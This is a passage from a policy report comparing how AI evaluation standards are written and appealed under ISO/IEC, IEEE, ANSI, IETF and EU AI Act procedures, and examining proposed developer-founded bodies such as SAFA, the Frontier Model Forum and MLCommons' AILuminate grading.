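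An appeal needed the support of two thirds of the boards' members to proceed. None of the four received it, according to the statement of 15 August reproduced in *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008). The statement came 20 weeks after the vote on the format had closed. Mackie noted that it did not explain why the boards found the appeals unconvincing. The rejection cleared the way for publication, which Quality Digest reported would go ahead, and ISO and IEC published the standard that November.

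The two-thirds rule made it very hard to get a hearing. On a board with 15 members, ten would have had to support an appeal, so six could stop it by voting no or abstaining. Reaching a conciliation panel required the same two-thirds majority that the format had needed among P-members to pass. The boards' refusal is therefore weak evidence about whether the complaints had merit. In their paper, the chief executives did address the merits, but they were defending a process that their own organisations had run.

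The rejection damaged trust in ISO. Within weeks, six of its members, including South Africa, publicly questioned its relevance, according to the Mail & Guardian's *SA joins ISO dissent over Microsoft decision* (2008).

The 2026 Directives contain neither the two-thirds threshold nor the conciliation panel. The management board must consider every appeal that reaches it and hear both sides. Under these rules, the four countries could have presented their case directly to the board, at least by video, although the board might still have found that JTC 1 had done nothing wrong. Clause 6 still does not require the board to give reasons for its decision, and it does not prevent board members from hearing an appeal about a ballot in which their own National Body voted.

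### One complaint under four sets of rules

Suppose an academic is in a working group drafting a standard on testing chatbots. Under the draft, a model passes if it gives harmful answers to no more than 5% of prompts. She presents data at two meetings suggesting the limit should be 1%. Both times, the convenor moves on without asking anyone to respond, and then declares consensus.

**ISO and IEC.** The expert can't appeal herself, so she has to persuade her country's mirror committee to support an appeal. Some of its members may work for developers that prefer the 5% figure, and others may see no reason to challenge a foreign convenor. Her National Body could also decide to vote against the draft without appealing.

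If the National Body takes up her case, it should focus its complaint on the convenor ignoring the objection rather than on the 5% figure. The definition of consensus requires an effort to take all views into account, so she has a good argument that the convenor broke the Directives. An appeal about the figure itself would have to overcome the limits in clause 6.1.3. If the standard were meant to support the AI Act, her government could also object to it under EU law.

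Some American experts can at least challenge their own mirror committee. AAMI, an American body that writes standards for medical devices, runs mirror committees for ISO work and allows appeals against them. Its appeals panel can send a matter back for reconsideration, and the losing side can then appeal to ANSI. For mirror committees that follow IEC work, AAMI's *UNSC/IEC TAGs* gives American parties who are directly and materially affected 30 days to complain. Such an appeal could help the academic if the mirror committee had refused to consider her data, but it could not change the convenor's decision. INCITS has its own procedures for SC 42's mirror committee.

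At IEEE, she could appeal as an individual. IEEE (2019) requires the standards board, after approving a standard, to tell everyone who voted no and still has an unresolved comment that they have a right to appeal. She can appeal sooner, because each standards committee has its own appeals procedure, which she must exhaust before going to the board.

The board handles only procedural complaints. It would hear her claim that the chair ignored an objection, but would return an appeal about the 5% limit and tell her to submit a technical comment on the draft. She would also have to show that the action harmed her and state the remedy she wants.

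IEEE SA appoints a three-member appeals panel from a pool of six to nine board members. Panel members must not have been directly involved in the dispute or stand to be materially affected by the result, and each side must find at least two of the three acceptable. For example, an academic appealing a decision by a working group chaired by a developer's employee could object to panel members from that company. Neither side may contact the panel about the case while it is pending.

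At board level, the appellant has 30 days to file. The secretary then has 30 days to send a notice of hearing, and the hearing takes place at the first board meeting at least 60 days later. The panel must decide within 30 days of the hearing and give its findings and reasons in writing. The board meets quarterly, so this stage takes about 21 to 34 weeks if everyone uses the time allowed. The parties can shorten it by agreeing to a telephone hearing.

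An appellant can appeal further to IEEE SA's board of governors. Under IEEE SA's rules, an appeal does not halt work on the draft, but a panel can order a remedy if it finds that a committee broke its procedures. If a committee-level panel has already heard the case, the appellant must show that this panel broke its own rules, and the board's panel can then only send the case back.

**ANSI.** ANSI reviews whether other organisations have followed proper procedures for American National Standards. It has accredited more than 240 of them, and each must offer a procedural appeal, according to ANSI's *Rights to appeal in the American National Standards Process*. Each must also tell people with unresolved objections about this right in writing. In February, ANSI (2026) confirmed that the 2025 edition of its requirements remained in force unchanged.

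The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, an accredited organisation, sets out its rules for a first appeal in *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025). Anyone with a direct and material interest can complain if a procedural failure may harm them. They must complain about an action within 30 days of being notified of it, but there is no deadline for complaining about a failure to act. At least three people with relevant knowledge hear the case, and none may have a real or apparent conflict of interest with the subject or the appellant. An academic who objects to a threshold might have to explain why it affects her materially, which would be much easier for a company whose model fails the test.

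If she loses, she can appeal to ANSI once its Board of Standards Review has approved the standard. She has 15 working days to file and must pay $1,200, which ANSI can reduce or waive for hardship. The board considers whether the organisation gave technical issues due process, which fits her complaint well, but it does not judge technical content. Each side gets 30 minutes at a hearing, followed by questions from the panel and, later, a written decision. She can then make a last appeal to ANSI's Appeals Board, which holds a hearing only if she first makes a plausible case that the decision was clearly wrong.

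ANSI's system also gives appeals the clearest power to stop a standard. AAMI, which is also accredited, suspends the contested action as soon as someone files a proper appeal. When NIST submits a standard to ANSI, it must declare that all appeals over the standard's approval are complete. An appeal within the organisation developing a standard can therefore delay approval, whereas an appeal to ANSI comes after approval.

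Any individual may appeal in the IETF, whether or not they belong to the working group. Under the IETF's 1996 process document, the academic could argue either that the group had not adequately considered her views or that it had made a technical choice serious enough to put the standard's quality at risk. She could therefore contest both the convenor's behaviour and the 5% limit.

A participant who disputes a working group's decision would first raise it with the group's chair, then with the area director, the steering group and finally the Internet Architecture Board. She has two months to appeal after the decision becomes public. The bodies that hear her must answer within a "reasonable period", with no fixed deadline. The chair is both the subject of the complaint and the first person to consider it. The area director probably appointed the chair and also sits on the steering group. The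 Architecture Board is more distant and can annul the steering group's decision. Filing an appeal does not automatically stop the work.

| | Who can appeal | Can they contest the 5% limit itself? | Who decides | Time to file | Does work stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | P-members | Yes, within narrow limits | National Bodies, then the boards | 8 weeks | Not before approval |
| IEEE | Individuals | No | Three uninvolved board members | 30 days | Not automatically |
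| ANSI | People and organisations materially affected | No | A panel without conflicts of interest, then ANSI | Often 30 days, then 15 working days | In some organisations |
| IETF | Any individual | Yes | The chair first, then higher bodies | 2 months | Not automatically |

The academic would have her best chance of an impartial hearing at IEEE or under ANSI's rules, but neither appeal would decide whether 5% is safe. The IETF would let her argue that point, but the people hearing her appeal may have worked with the chair for years. In ISO and IEC, a country can appeal on both procedural and technical grounds, but she would have to find one willing to do so. It is slightly odd that ANSI requires a right of appeal for people affected by American standards but administers an international committee where they have no such right.

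### Should experts be able to appeal?

The case for letting only countries appeal is that ISO and IEC are federations, and a national mirror committee can filter out weak complaints. If one in a hundred of SC 42's experts appealed each year, the committee would have to handle about eight cases. Some experts might also appeal on behalf of their employers. A developer with 12 people in a working group could delay a strict test by filing one appeal after another. ANSI's fee would hardly deter such a company, although it might deter an academic.

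Filtering appeals through a mirror committee works badly, though, when its members have an interest in the decision. Often only the experts in the room saw a convenor ignore an objection, and the confidentiality rules stop them from describing it publicly. If their National Body doesn't want to act, they can complain under the codes of conduct, but these cover individual behaviour and not the text of a standard. Their main alternative would be an appeal to someone outside the mirror committee.

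ISO and IEC could admit such appeals without opening every technical choice to dispute. For example, they could let an expert complain to the parent committee that a convenor had failed to address a minuted objection. Three people from National Bodies with no part in the dispute could decide within six weeks whether the working group had to discuss it again. They would not rule on whether the limit should be 1% or 5%. Work on the draft could continue in the meantime, but the final ballot would not open until they had decided. Allowing each employer only one appeal per draft would prevent a large company from filing a dozen.

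## Public control of AI standard-writing in the European Union

The result of an appeal matters more when the contested standard can gain legal force. In the European Union, a standard written by JTC 21 can determine how a company shows that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission therefore supervises the committee's work, and governments can object to the finished standard. For the most advanced AI models, the Commission went further and appointed the chairs who led the drafting.

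### How a private text gains legal effect

The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, but leaves the details of measuring it to standards. European product law has worked this way since 1985, as the European Commission explained in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman.

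The process starts with a standardisation request, in which the Commission sets out what the standards must cover and when they are due. The Commission must first consult the European standards bodies and the interest groups that the EU funds, and a committee of member states votes on the request. CEN and CENELEC received their first request on AI in 2023 and an amended one in 2025, after the AI Act had become law.

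JTC 21's working groups then draft the texts, sometimes together with SC 42. SC 42 leads the joint project on evaluating language-processing systems (ISO/IEC 23282), according to the November edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). ISO and IEC's rules on chairs and convenors can therefore influence a text that later has legal effect in Europe. Each candidate for harmonised status also needs an annex matching its clauses to the articles of the law.

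The Commission assesses each standard after CEN and CENELEC finish it. It can hire outside consultants, but for AI it decided to rely on its own staff, mainly in the AI Office, the department that supervises the AI Act. The staff will use the consultants' checklist, which the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist's criteria, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. A clause that required "an appropriate number of attempts" per question would probably fail both criteria.

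The consumer organisation BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) had already proposed replacing the consultants with a scrutiny board inside the Commission, with expertise in many disciplines besides engineering. The AI Office's review moves the work to public officials, as BEUC wanted, but does not create a separate board.

If a standard satisfies the law, the Commission must publish a reference to it in the Official Journal without delay, and the presumption of conformity begins. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers. Companies that do not use the standard have to prove by other means that their systems comply.

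The Commission also monitors the drafting. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, citing the Commission's detailed monitoring of how standards bodies produce them. Seven Commission officials now observe JTC 21 and may advise the experts but not vote or draft. In February 2025, a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together.

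The Commission maintains that it can reject a standard that falls short of the law but has no power to interfere in its technical content. For example, if the AI Act does not settle whether a system may give harmful answers to 5% of the prompts in a safety test or only 1%, officials can insist that the standard be clear, but the committee writing the standard chooses the figure.

### What Regulation 1025/2012 requires

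*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) sets the general rules for European standards. Article 5 obliges the standards bodies to "encourage and facilitate" appropriate representation of everyone with a stake, including small firms, consumers, and environmental and social groups. The duty applies from the first proposal to later revisions. The article does not guarantee any group a vote or a minimum number of seats, so a committee with an industry majority can comply.

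The standards bodies must report to the Commission each year on how they meet this duty. The request on AI also requires a report every six months, including on how small firms and civil society took part. These reports let the Commission put pressure on CEN and CENELEC.

Under a 2022 amendment, only representatives of the National Bodies may decide whether to accept a Commission request for a standard, start the necessary projects, and adopt, revise or withdraw the standard. This mainly affected ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, where companies are members and can vote. It changed little for CEN and CENELEC, whose members were already National Bodies. The amendment did not change who may draft a standard, so a developer's employee can still write a clause that the National Bodies vote on.

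### Government objections and common specifications

A member state or the European Parliament can challenge a harmonised standard under Article 11. The objector must explain in detail why the standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission then consults a committee of member states or other experts and decides whether to cite the standard in full, with restrictions or not at all. It can also restrict or withdraw a reference it has already published, but the member states' committee can block that decision. Before publication, the committee can only advise.

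Consumer groups, companies and individual experts have no such right. The academic who thought a 5% limit too lenient would have to persuade her government or the Parliament to object. She would also have to show that the standard fails to meet the AI Act's requirements, because Article 11 contains no separate ground for unfair procedure or a conflict of interest. Proof that the convenor ignored her data would not be enough by itself. Article 11 also sets no deadline for the Commission to answer an objection.

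The Commission can bypass the standards bodies by writing what the AI Act calls common specifications. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025) describes these as a fallback for when harmonised standards are impossible or insufficient. Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission may use them if no standards body accepts its request, or if the standards arrive late, depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no relevant standard in the Official Journal and none expected within a reasonable time.

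Following a common specification gives a company the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. But a specification is harder to depart from than a standard, because a company that doesn't follow it has to justify its alternative as at least equivalent.

The AI standards seem to have been late enough since August 2025 to meet one of the conditions for common specifications, but in February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance and said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Its caution is understandable, because officials writing specifications would need much the same data and testing experience that the committee gets from developers. But CEN and CENELEC have less reason to fear being replaced if the Commission is reluctant to replace them.

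### The exceptional measures of October 2025

The AI standards were due by August 2025, but Kroet (2025) reported that April that CEN and CENELEC had told Euronews the work would probably continue into 2026. At the time, the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, so companies faced obligations without the standards that would help them comply.

A presentation in the register of the Council of the EU gave several reasons for the delay, including technical complexity, the time needed to reach consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. Broader participation could slow the work further, because newcomers from charities and universities need time to learn the procedure.

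On 30 September 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC postponed new JTC 21 projects that did not directly serve the Commission's request. At a meeting from 14 to 16 October, they changed how the committee would finish the overdue standards.

| Step | Normal route | Exceptional route |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The working group writes the text | A small group of experts finalises the six drafts in question |
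| Working group's role | It agrees the draft | It receives the draft for information and final comments |
| Public enquiry | National Bodies vote and anyone affected can comment | The same |
| Comments from the enquiry | The working group deals with them before the Formal Vote | They wait for the next version of the standard |
| Formal Vote | National Bodies vote again | No second vote if the enquiry vote is positive |

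The drafting group covered only six of the most delayed drafts, but ETUC describes the option of skipping the Formal Vote without limiting it to those six.

Suppose a National Body supports most of a draft on robustness but objects to a 5% error limit. On the normal route, it can vote yes in the enquiry, attach a comment and wait for the working group's response. If the limit stays at 5%, it can still vote no in the Formal Vote. On the exceptional route, a draft that passes the enquiry goes to publication without a Formal Vote, so the National Body must vote no in the enquiry if it wants to stop the clause. If it is outvoted, the 5% limit could gain legal effect before anyone has dealt with the comment.

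Leaders of several AI standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process. They believed that giving drafts to handpicked experts broke the bodies' own rules, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). People involved in the drafting also warned that the shortened process would probably do serious harm to standardisation, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). The project leaders had a personal stake, since the boards were taking work away from them, but they also knew the drafts well, and Regulation 1025/2012 requires standards of this kind to be based on consensus.

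CEN and CENELEC defended the decision on 23 October, the day the objections became public. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the measures were exceptional and temporary, the working groups would still see every draft, and the enquiry would remain open to all. The two bodies had also consulted the four EU-funded interest groups. ETUC reported that JTC 21's chair then worked with convenors and project leaders on a plan to carry out the decision while taking experts' concerns into account.

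The small drafting group is easier to defend than the missing vote, because small groups often write better prose than large ones and others could still criticise the result. The selection of its members is more troubling, because CEN and CENELEC asked for experts already active in the committee, which favours people whose employers pay for their time. Their announcement did not require a balance of interests or disclosure of clients.

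Deferring the comments is a more serious loss. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that any stakeholder could review a draft and comment during the enquiry, and presented this as a safeguard for fundamental rights. By then CEN and CENELEC had decided that, if the vote was positive, those comments could wait until after publication. A consumer group that found an error could be sure of having it considered before publication only if enough National Bodies voted no.

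The argument from urgency is now much weaker. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, to allow time for the standards and other support, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). CEN and CENELEC had been aiming for the last quarter of 2026. Meeting that target would leave about a year before the first new date, probably enough time to answer the comments and hold a Formal Vote.

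### The first standard to gain legal effect

Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that by the end of November 2026 the Commission had cited one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, on quality management. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to have documented procedures for matters such as design, testing and handling incidents. A developer that follows the standard is presumed to comply with that article only.

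The working group for EN 18286 agreed unanimously on the text without the special drafting group. It did so on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began. This agreement suggests that ordinary consensus can work in JTC 21, although agreement is probably easier on a company's internal procedures than on a numerical limit that its product might fail. The public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026.

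The standards more directly about testing were further behind. In November 2025, JTC 21 was still expecting its first working drafts on datasets and bias, and had only recently settled a new scope for its text on accuracy and robustness. The Commission had not cited any of these in the Official Journal when it cited EN 18286. More than a year after the original deadline, companies therefore had an official standard for quality management but none for measuring whether a high-risk system was accurate enough.

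### Access to minutes and membership lists

Public supervision is of limited use to outsiders who cannot follow it. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that JTC 21's members could see its membership list and minutes on an internal platform, but that data protection and copyright prevented wider release. A code of conduct also restricts JTC 21's participants from revealing who said what, or who the speaker works for, unless the official minutes include that information.

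In the 2024 *Public.Resource.Org* case, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission later replied that the ruling does not cover drafts or minutes, because a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. It also argued that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Lewis and colleagues note that ISO and IEC, which earn part of their income from selling standards, have gone to court over access even to finished texts.

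In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and asked what legal means the Commission had to require more openness. In November she called on the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), though her recommendations are not binding.

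People have the best chance of changing a clause while it is still a draft, though the Commission is probably right that a draft is not yet law.

Corporate Europe Observatory had asked the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission refused because such rules would exclude companies that develop AI and deprive JTC 21 of their expertise. That objection applies much less to a rule limited to chairs and convenors, and the Commission had already set such a rule in another process.

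### The Code of Practice and its appointed chairs

The standardisation request covers high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the AI Act relies on a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. A developer that signs the code can use it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but the code does not give the presumption of conformity that a cited standard would.

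The code's chapter on safety and security comes closer to an evaluation standard for advanced AI than EN 18286 does. Developers that sign it commit to evaluating their most capable models, making a serious effort to draw out dangerous capabilities and, with some exceptions, bringing in independent external evaluators. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code requires extensive measures against misuse, which the Act itself covers relatively little. But the code does not specify a number of attempts per question or a maximum share of harmful answers, and developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

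In July 2024 the AI Office invited experts to apply to lead the drafting. It looked for subject knowledge, the ability to do the work and independence. Independence meant having no financial or other interests that could affect impartiality, and candidates had to declare any they had. The AI Office also considered gender and geographical balance. By the end of September it had appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs, mostly from universities and research organisations, to four working groups. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

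These chairs had far more control over the text than a chair in ISO or IEC has. They and the vice-chairs wrote it. Nearly 1,000 participants could attend meetings and comment on successive drafts, but they did not vote on the text. The Commission and a board of member states then assessed whether the finished code was adequate.

Developers took part in the general meetings and also had separate workshops with the chairs. The AI Office had announced these workshops at the outset, because developers would have to apply the code. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that this arrangement gave developers privileged access. They argued that other participants had far fewer chances to speak to the chairs and often could do little more in meetings than submit questions online and vote for other people's questions.

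Separate workshops can be useful because a chair from a university may need to ask a developer how long a test takes, and the company may not want to answer in front of its competitors. But the other participants cannot correct a claim they have not heard. For example, a developer might tell the chairs that ten attempts per question would delay every release by a month, and an independent tester who knew that the work takes two days would not be there to correct it. The chairs could have reduced this problem by publishing a summary after each workshop and inviting replies before they revised the draft.

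The two groups also objected to the AI Office using consultancies with commercial ties to large technology companies to help organise the process. Such contractors may summarise hundreds of comments for chairs who have no time to read them all. They do not decide what a code requires, but their summaries can make an objection look isolated or widely shared. EU procurement rules allow the Commission to reject bidders with conflicting professional interests, so it could screen contractors as well as chairs.

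Public appointment dealt with the problem it was designed to address. Anyone could find out who the chairs were and where they worked, and no developer employed the person who decided whether to change the text in response to its objection. The Commission was also able to find qualified people outside the companies, at least for 13 posts that lasted less than a year. SC 42 has about as many leading posts to fill, but their terms are much longer.

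Developers still had bargaining power despite the independent chairs, because the code is voluntary. A strict code that no developer signed would have achieved little, so the chairs had to consider what the companies would accept. Meta refused to sign the final version, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A harmonised standard is also voluntary, but its legal effect does not depend on developers signing it.

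The arrangement also concentrated power in the Commission, which selected the chairs, helped to assess their work and now enforces the rules the code explains. A chair who disagreed with the AI Office could resign or object publicly, but had no separate body to appeal to, and participants were in a similar position. By contrast, an ISO or IEC committee chair must win the votes of National Bodies, and those bodies can appeal.

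The Commission could not simply appoint JTC 21's chair, since it regards the organisation of CEN and CENELEC as their internal matter. But it could use its existing powers to ask for more disclosure. The request on AI already obliges the two bodies to report on participation, and a future request could ask them to list the employers, clients and relevant shareholdings of chairs, convenors and project leaders. This rule would have to apply during drafting, because Article 10 of the regulation requires the Commission to cite a harmonised standard that satisfies the law. The Commission would therefore have difficulty refusing a finished standard merely because its convenor had hidden a client.

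## Standards bodies founded by AI developers

The European Commission chose independent chairs for its code of practice, but developers can also write standards in a body that they set up and control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to found one for the most advanced models, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They are basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA gets its powers from federal law, but SAFA would start without such a law.

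### How the plan came about

On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis called for an American-led standards body for frontier AI, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and testers would check them for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

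Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Officials drafted an executive order, but the work stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's summary of reporting by the news site The Information. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

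The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing such a body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information reported the timetable on 24 September in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

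OpenAI has confirmed only the joint work. The proposed body's name, its tasks and the candidates for its top posts come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that her outlet had not verified these details.

The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but in early December it still appeared to be only a plan. On 4 December, executives from all three went to Buckingham Palace for the launch of the Dumfries House Principles for AI, which King Charles had promoted. Under the principles, developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but the principles are not meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

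### What SAFA would do, and who might lead it

In 李's account, SAFA would have four main tasks:

- support third-party testing of models before release
- write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify how developers should carry out the safety commitments they have already made
- set up a system for certifying independent auditors.

SAFA would also write the criteria for which models need an evaluation, and the founders have a stake in where it sets the threshold. If the threshold is at the level of the founders' newest models, rivals who are half a year behind avoid the tests and their cost. If it is lower, those rivals have to pay for tests of models weaker than the ones the founders already sell. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough.

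The companies had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that people in the industry doubt it has the expertise and money to keep up. A body that both wrote and ran a test would be in an awkward position if an outsider found a fault in the method, because admitting the fault would cast doubt on every result the body had already issued.

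The people considered for the leadership included Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump's White House on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached both. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were also on the list, though some of those named had not been formally contacted and may no longer be under consideration.

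SAFA's possible science advisers show how hard it is to find experts without ties. Paul Christiano advises CAISI but also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which links him directly to one of SAFA's founders. Beth Barnes founded and runs METR, a non-profit that tests developers' models. If SAFA certifies auditors, she could be advising on criteria that METR would have to meet. Both have technical knowledge that SAFA would need. Publicly declaring these ties might be enough for an adviser, but it would be less adequate for someone with a vote on the standards.

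The companies do not appear to have announced how many seats SAFA's board would have, who would fill them or who would fund SAFA. In July Hassabis expected most of the money for his proposed body to come from industry, because testing needs expensive computing power and skilled staff. If the three founders each paid a third of the budget, a founder that disliked a test could threaten to leave and withdraw its share.

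### What makes FINRA more than a trade association

FINRA is private and funded by the industry, as SAFA probably would be. Its authority comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to join a registered securities association, which in practice means FINRA. A firm that is expelled generally has to stop serving the public, so even a large firm has reason to fear FINRA.

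The board's makeup limits the firms' influence. Public governors must outnumber industry governors and may not have a material business relationship with a brokerage. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with three seats for small firms, one for a medium-sized firm and three for large firms, so the largest firms cannot take all the industry seats.

A public majority can still weaken over time. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes a concern about "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest change and pull the board away from public priorities. For example, if a board has 11 public and 10 industry members, and one public member starts voting with the industry in the hope of a job at a brokerage, the industry has 11 of the 21 votes even though the formal membership hasn't changed.

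FINRA also needs approval for most new rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises it. The SEC publishes each proposal for comment and approves it only if it is consistent with the law. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative. Review of a contested rule can take up to 240 days, about five times the seven weeks that a model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. An AI standards body would need a faster procedure for details that depend on current models.

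Firms and brokers can appeal a penalty from a FINRA hearing panel to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Someone who objects to a rule can comment to the SEC and, if the approved rule harms them, ask a court to review the approval. Under a similar system, an academic who thought a 5% limit on harmful answers was too lenient could at least write to a public agency, though she might not be able to show enough harm to go to court.

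| | FINRA | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Required by law for most brokerages | Voluntary |
| Board | More public than industry governors | Not announced |
| New rules | The SEC approves most of them | No government oversight |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not announced |
| Appeals | Internal council, SEC, federal court | Not announced |

SAFA could reproduce some of this by contract. Its members could agree to a public majority on the board, independent arbitration and fines for breaking the rules, and a court could enforce the agreement. But a contract would not bind a developer that never joined, and members would probably insist on a right to leave. Large buyers or insurers could discourage them from leaving by requiring a SAFA certificate.

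Giving a private body stronger powers without public supervision could also create legal problems. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the firm would probably succeed in arguing that a private organisation cannot put a company out of business without government review.

### Who runs the Frontier Model Forum

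Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined it. It works on biological and cyber risks, AI security and the frameworks in which developers set out their safety policies. SAFA's founders envisage a body that has more power to act than the Forum and could take a direct part in testing.

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for business associations. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it is funded by members' fees, led by an executive director and overseen by an operating board of member representatives. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) shows that the board had six members in December 2025, one from each company. All held posts at those companies, mostly in policy. They included Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's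 head of national security policy and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer.

Such a board is normal for a trade association, whose members expect their own people to run it. It could hardly have a rule against ties to developers, since people sit on it to represent them. In 2023 the founders also promised an advisory board with a range of backgrounds and perspectives, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*. The later description of the Forum's governance mentions only the director and the operating board.

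The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of taking safety seriously and intend to contribute to the Forum's work. The Forum defines "frontier" broadly so that companies slightly behind the leaders can join, but universities, consumer groups and most test laboratories cannot meet the first requirement.

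Closed membership makes sense when companies compare methods for attacking their own models, since publishing those methods could help criminals. It is much harder to justify for evaluation standards that customers and governments are supposed to rely on. The Forum's guidance would also fail the WTO's openness test for international standards.

### MLCommons and its safety grades

MLCommons, the industry consortium with liaison status at SC 42, admits universities as well as companies. Its first board, in 2020, had one academic, Vijay Janapa Reddi of Harvard, and representatives of Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia. Companies therefore had a majority, as they do at the Forum.

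The leadership of its safety work was more balanced. Percy Liang of Stanford, Joaquin Vanschoren of Eindhoven University of Technology and Peter Mattson of Google co-chaired the working group that developed AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots published in December 2024. Academics held two of the three chairs, so the developer's employee could not outvote them. But Mattson was also president of the consortium, which probably gave him more influence than the other chairs.

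AILuminate contains 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons keeps half of them secret, which makes it hard for a developer to train a model on the test, regardless of who sits on the committee.

The grading method depends much more on the committee's judgement. MLCommons compares a chatbot's share of unacceptable answers with that of a reference system built from small, openly available models. A chatbot gets "Very Good" if its share is less than half the reference system's, "Good" if it is between half and one and a half times as high, "Fair" if it is up to three times as high, and "Poor" if it is higher still. Only the top grade, "Excellent", uses a fixed limit, which is 0.1% of answers.

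Suppose a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to 1.5% of the prompts.

| Reference system's unacceptable answers | Chatbot's share relative to the reference | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 0.38 times | Very Good |
| 2.0% | 0.75 times | Good |
| 0.8% | 1.88 times | Fair |
| 0.4% | 3.75 times | Poor |

The chatbot is the same in every row, so whoever picks the reference system influences the grades as much as someone who sets a pass mark. A relative grade lets the benchmark get stricter as models improve, but a buyer who sees only the word "Good" cannot tell how often the chatbot gives a harmful answer.

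### The White House accord and the international pledges

On 29 September, five days after SAFA's name became public, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the National Law Review, the accord is not legally binding and designates no federal agency to supervise it. The accord calls for companies to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

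The accord also says the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. It does not specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, how auditors should test or whether anyone must publish their findings. SAFA plans to cover at least the first two. If the other signatories accepted SAFA's rules, three of the six companies would have set the qualifications for auditors that all six hire.

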